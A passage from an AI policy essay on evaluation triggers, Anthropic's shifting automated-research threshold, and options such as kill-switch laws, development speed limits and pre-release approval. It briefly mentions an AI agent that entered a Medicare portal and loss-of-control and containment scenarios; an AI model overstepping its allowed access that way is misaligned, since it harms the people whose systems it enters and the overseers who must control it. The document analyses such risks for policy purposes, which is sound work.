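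Evidence on outside tests is less encouraging. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, which contained 1,120 findings about leading models. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible safety hazard by the companies' own published standards; 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86 percent), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one led to binding action.

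The 86 percent may overstate the share of warnings that companies ignored, because a response counted only if the company documented it publicly and credited the finding. A flaw that engineers quietly fixed would be counted as ignored. Companies also have less obligation to act on an outsider's result than on a test named in their own policy. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company quietly fixed a flaw or did nothing, so a policy that depends on companies responding to tests needs a way to check that they did.

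### Why triggers appeal to people who disagree

People who expect dangerous AI soon and people who doubt it will ever arrive can both accept an if-then commitment. The first group expects it to require strong safeguards soon, while the second expects it to cost little more than the tests. Karnofsky considers this one of its main attractions. Developers of weaker models don't have to pay for protection they don't need, and users keep access to harmless tools. Agreeing on the conditions beforehand also avoids the confusion of 1976, when nobody could say what evidence would stop the swine flu vaccinations.

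A trigger can also speed up work on safeguards long before any developer reaches it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls that one original goal was to make developers treat safeguards as urgent, since a company that has promised not to build a model without them has a reason to prepare them. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to prepare for ASL-3. On this view, the deadline a trigger creates matters more than the alert, and R can begin before the test result.

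Google DeepMind's researchers gave a reason to expect enough warning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They assume that general AI ability will not make large jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow fairly smoothly. Developers would then meet mild versions of a danger before severe ones, and could find out which safeguards fail while the stakes are still low. If the assumption is right, a jump too large for any safety buffer is unlikely.

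The assumption is plausible, but it concerns progress per unit of effort, not per month. According to the same paper, AI could speed up AI research, in which case smooth progress could still be very fast in calendar time. Continuity therefore limits the size of a jump but sets no minimum for d. COVID-19 also spread continuously, and China still had only a few weeks to respond.

### Vague, revised or crossed between tests

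One version of OpenAI's High level for hacking requires a model to automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" from start to finish. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls this level "pretty vague" and notes that AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work. AI helped attackers in roughly this way in the 2025 espionage campaign. Honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model that gave such help had reached the High level.

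Some definitions also ensure that the signal comes late. OpenAI counts self-improvement as Critical if its models improve by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. Three months at that pace would produce 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before the condition was met. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. It also uses an earlier indicator, a research agent better than any human scientist, but that is harder to define.

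Companies have changed their thresholds and safeguards shortly before they were due to apply. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the danger at this level came mainly from the many people who might get around its filters. That may be correct, but Anthropic was poorly placed to judge the standard because it was about to be bound by it.

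All of these problems arose within a single year with Anthropic's threshold for automated research. On 10 February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force, but wrote that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic clarified the new threshold in April and revised it again in July.

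Under the July text, one way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to reach double its normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is automating research. Anthropic specified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI tools. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The next day, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's wider investigation that Anthropic had crossed it.

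On 10 November Anthropic stated in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares successive versions of the prospectus and finds that the 2 November version added an admission that the company had noticed an earlier acceleration only after it happened. Zinner also reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not met the threshold in July.

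If the July models did cross the threshold, 118 days passed before Anthropic said so, enough time for a full doubling of ability at d = 4 and almost two at d = 2. Anthropic eventually declared the threshold met before its current models had clearly met it, so the revisions do not look like a simple attempt to escape the commitment. Acting on a forecast also reduces the delay that T and A cause, but outsiders cannot check this forecast because Anthropic had METR withhold its predictions for future models from publication.

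Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause, since neither of the two competitive situations in its policy clearly applied. GovAI thinks being honest about such limits is better than keeping promises that a company will not follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Anthropic does promise some measures in the policy, including ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, and an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than outsiders do. On 10 November Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision.

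The jailbreak method, at least for biological weapons, had been ready for five weeks at the time of Anthropic's announcement, because the company had started work on it in February. If Anthropic had waited until the announcement to start, the 229 days of work would have ended in late June 2027.

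## AI safety policies that act before the evidence is in

Anthropic's early start on its method for blocking jailbreaks used some of one company's staff time, and would have done little harm if the threshold had turned out to be years away. A government that requires approval for every release, or bans a line of research, puts a far greater burden on developers and users before anyone has shown the danger.

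### The evidence dilemma and the dilemma of control

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. So R grows while people wait for a clearer signal. A model that thousands of companies have built products on would take much longer to withdraw than ChatGPT's flattering update did.

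Collingridge recommended choices whose mistakes would show up quickly and be easy to correct. He did not conclude that governments should always act early. Policies adopted before the evidence is in differ a great deal in how well they meet his standard.

| Measure | Cost and reversibility | Effect on the usable margin | Example and status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response capacity and legal powers | Low cost; easy to reverse | Shortens D and R | AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July |
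| Baseline safeguards for all advanced models | Moderate cost on every model; rules can be relaxed | Completes R before the signal | Federal safety standards in the SAFE AI Act, a draft |
| Slower development | High cost; lost time cannot be recovered | Lengthens L | 60 to 90-day wait, proposed; Anthropic's 14-day version, voluntary |
| Approval before release | High cost; a refusal can be reversed | Delays harm from release while D runs | MONITOR Act, introduced in December |
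| Ban on a line of work | Potentially the highest cost; reversible in law | Postpones the harm for as long as the ban holds | Power to stop fully automated AI research, in the SAFE AI Act draft |

None of these American bills is law. California's transparency law is in force, and the European Union has banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, since February 2025.

### Powers and plans

The least burdensome measures make a later response faster. On 23 July 2026, Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).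 This would shorten R, and it would shorten part of D because the law would already specify who decides. Silicon Valley Bank had not prepared in this way when it needed emergency loans.

Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would affect only D. As Rep. Whitesides describes it, CAISI would track how far AI systems can research and develop their own successors.

A government also has to decide what to prepare for. Britain put an influenza pandemic at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but did not plan for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue against preparing mainly for the most likely danger. It proposes listing the actions a government might need to take, such as containing a deployed model, and checking each one against a wide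 range of scenarios.

Their scenarios cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI and the concentration of power. For each type of threat, they vary three features, such as whether the harm was intended, which gives eight combinations. Raters judge whether an action applies in each scenario, whether the government could take it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects. A "no-regret" rule favours actions that help in many scenarios without serious side effects, while an "insurance" rule favours actions that are indispensable in the worst scenarios.

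In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 possible actions. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule, except one that counted only actions able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32 percent. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 actions, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, at most two per action, and put little weight on the ranking. The more useful result is that a government may be able to agree on some preparations before it agrees on how likely each danger is.

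### Safeguards for every advanced model

A baseline safeguard applies whether or not a test has detected a danger, like the capital buffers that many bank regulators now require in ordinary times. If it works, the response is already in place before any warning arrives. The drawback is that developers also pay for it on models that turn out to be harmless.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is a modest version of this approach. It lets companies design their own protections but requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a response to the evidence dilemma because it produces evidence for later rules. The law therefore shortens D more than R. They recommend that California next strengthen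 independent evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

The SAFE AI Act would go further by requiring models to meet government safety standards. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives released an outline on 19 November 2026 and a draft text on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as the strongest of three major bills before Congress. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, contains no binding federal safety standards.

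The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, most measures would begin in July 2028. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold over those 18 months (2^(18/4)). Waiting for a clearer signal before passing such a law would add the same 18 months to R.

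### Slowing development

A slower pace lengthens L, which preparation cannot do. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines legislation that would create a waiting period, at first of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

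The proposal targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous to let this run without human intervention or understanding.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

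The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, replied the next day that these steps were welcome but far too small. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's estimates of how much each step would delay two milestones.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
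| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of wide distributions. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. According to the same model, Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continued during it. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

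Two extra months is also short compared with the seven or more Anthropic needed to finish its ASL-3 protections. Lifland thinks researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, so making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

### The economics of a speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a formal argument for controlling how fast firms scale up a technology. In its model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. People learn more as they use it more, but the firm cannot scale it back down if it turns out to be bad. They also learn by waiting, which delays any benefits.

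The firm cares more about gains, relative to losses, than society does. Suppose that scaling up is worth +10 to society if the technology is good and −10 if it is bad, while the firm values these outcomes at +20 and −5. Society should go ahead only if the technology is more likely than not to be good. The firm will go ahead if

20p − 5(1 − p) > 0, or p > 20 percent,

where p is the probability that the technology is good. Between 20 and 50 percent, the firm proceeds when society would prefer to wait.

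The regulator's best response is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology at each date if it were in charge, caps the firm at that level, and updates the cap as it learns more. The firm can choose any level below the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy in their model offers a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm privately learns and however strongly it favours gains over losses.

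The proof first considers a firm that has no information the regulator lacks. With such a firm, the regulator's best option is to choose the path itself, and the cap achieves that. A firm that moves more slowly than the cap allows does so because it has learned something worrying or might soon, and its caution also benefits society. A second theorem, for a technology with a finite number of levels, shows that among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

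The model can also include safeguards by letting a bad technology become good over time as people find ways to reduce its harms. Waiting then has a second benefit because it gives people time to complete R.

These results support using a speed limit but don't determine how low it should be. A regulator confident that AI was safe would set a high limit. The regulator must also be able to measure how far the technology has scaled and enforce the limit. The economic model has only one firm, so it leaves out a rival that speeds up when the first firm slows down. It also assumes that a firm cannot scale back, which fits a downloadable AI model better than one the developer runs on its own servers. By this standard, Amodei's fixed wait is a crude speed limit, although it would be more adaptive if an agency could lengthen it.

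### Approval and bans

When a model needs approval, developers cannot release it while officials decide, so a slow decision delays the benefits rather than using up the warning time. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval for advanced models, on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Independent organisations would evaluate the models.

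Approval works only if the reviewers ask the right questions. The FAA certified the 737 MAX based on an inadequate safety assessment. Approval before release also does not cover models in internal use, such as the agent that entered the Medicare portal. The SAFE AI Act would cover these models too, with government evaluators working inside the companies.

The same draft would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. It is hard to decide where such a ban should start. Amodei points out that AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters data, and that this is on the same spectrum as a model building its successor alone. A ban that covered data-filtering code would stop ordinary engineering, but waiting to ban only the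 fully automated work might be too late.

### The case against early restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against early restriction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve fast. They also argue that policies to keep powerful AI in few hands fail once one capable model leaks or one developer refuses to comply, and that until then these policies concentrate power in a few companies whose mistakes affect everyone.

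Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning defences that limit harm no matter who builds the model. A model often can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but an email filter can still catch the fraud. Resilience also helps against dangers unrelated to AI. For example, better firewalls would have helped against WannaCry.

Delay also has a cost in lives if AI speeds up medicine. Amodei acknowledges this in the essay that calls for slowing down, recalling that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose that AI-designed treatments would save 600,000 lives a year, and that slower development postpones them by two months. That delay costs 100,000 lives. If an AI catastrophe would kill a billion people, the delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than

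100,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.01 percent

This threshold is easy to meet for anyone who thinks the risk is substantial and that safety researchers would use the two months well. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that the extra time would not change it, should oppose the delay.

Early rules may also target the wrong thing. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act, since revised, covered any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. A threshold based on training compute could therefore miss a smaller model that is just as dangerous.

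Large companies may shape the rules to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's call to slow down came when Anthropic was winning the commercial race, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A leaked bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers gives this concern some support. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Strict rules can also favour large companies, because small ones struggle to pay for compliance. The July FRONTIER Act was meant to limit this by requiring annual audits only from developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

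Finally, rivals may not slow down. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, trail the leading closed models by two to seven months, American companies could delay by two months and still be ahead according to most estimates of the gap, but not if they delayed for years.

### How supporters of early action reply

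*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, accepts that policy should follow evidence but points out that AI companies hold much of it and decide what to study and publish. If regulators must wait for strong proof, the companies benefit from not producing it. The tobacco industry used calls for more research to delay regulation for decades. The paper therefore recommends that governments start with rules that reveal evidence, such as requiring companies to document risks, report incidents and give outside researchers access.

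This reply is convincing for measures that reveal information. A duty to report Boeing's 2012 simulator result, for example, would have placed little burden on the company. The reply gives less support to bans or long delays, because missing evidence does not by itself show that a danger is large.

The argument from slow adoption also has a weakness, because defenders are often the slow adopters. English doctors' practices were slow to install the Windows patch in 2017, while the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign was already using AI for most of its work. Resilience takes time to build, so it too depends on early action.

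On China, Lifland accepts that a slowdown of many years would require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project favors pausing AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then trying to negotiate. If negotiations failed, development would resume as slowly as possible without letting China take the lead. Any agreement would need a way to check compliance. Anthropic said a pause would require the leading developers to take part, with credible proof that they had slowed, Scientific American reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to slow China down. Their argument answers the China objection to a wait of two or three months, but not to a slowdown of years.

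### Preparing early and restricting on a trigger

A mixed policy builds the safeguards and legal powers now but imposes the burdensome restrictions only when a trigger is met. In 1976, officials could have similarly made the swine flu vaccine without starting injections. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar approach, in which governments prepare contingency plans for fast AI progress and set explicit triggers for reassessing them. One suggested trigger is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research.

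We can test this policy by assuming that AI ability doubles every four months and that the alert level is two doublings below the dangerous level. The lead time, L, is then eight months. Tests run every three months and take a month to analyze, so the detection delay, D, is up to four months. Safeguards take six months to build, or one month to switch on if they already exist.

| Policy | L (months) | D | R | M |
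|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start building at the alert | 8 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Same, with progress slowed by two months | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Build beforehand, switch on at the alert | 8 | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Same, but ability doubles every two months | 4 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Same, with monthly tests | 4 | 2 | 1 | +1 |

In this case, preparation gains five months, while slowing down gains two. Preparation also lets users keep the model's benefits until the alert, and a false alarm leads only to a temporary restriction. But if progress speeds up, preparation alone is not enough unless testing speeds up too.

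The mixed policy fails when harm comes without a usable signal, as in the Medicare breach, or when nobody can carry out the restriction. For open-weight models, the trigger therefore has to come before release.

Officials may also hesitate when the result is ambiguous. Requiring restrictions to begin when a developer cannot rule out the danger would reduce this problem but cause more false alarms. Preparations also decay, as pandemic stockpiles did after 2009.

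The most serious failure occurs when nobody yet knows how to build the safeguard. Filters against biological misuse and plans for emergency shutdowns already exist in some form, so developers and governments can prepare them. If Lifland is right, a reliable method of aligning superintelligent AI does not exist and may take many years to find. Suppose it takes five years, and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months. Task length would then double 15 times while the research was under way. To give five years' warning before models could complete eight-hour tasks, an alert would have had to go off when they could complete tasks of about one second. No useful test could trigger an alert that early, so the only ways to gain time would be to start the research sooner or slow development.
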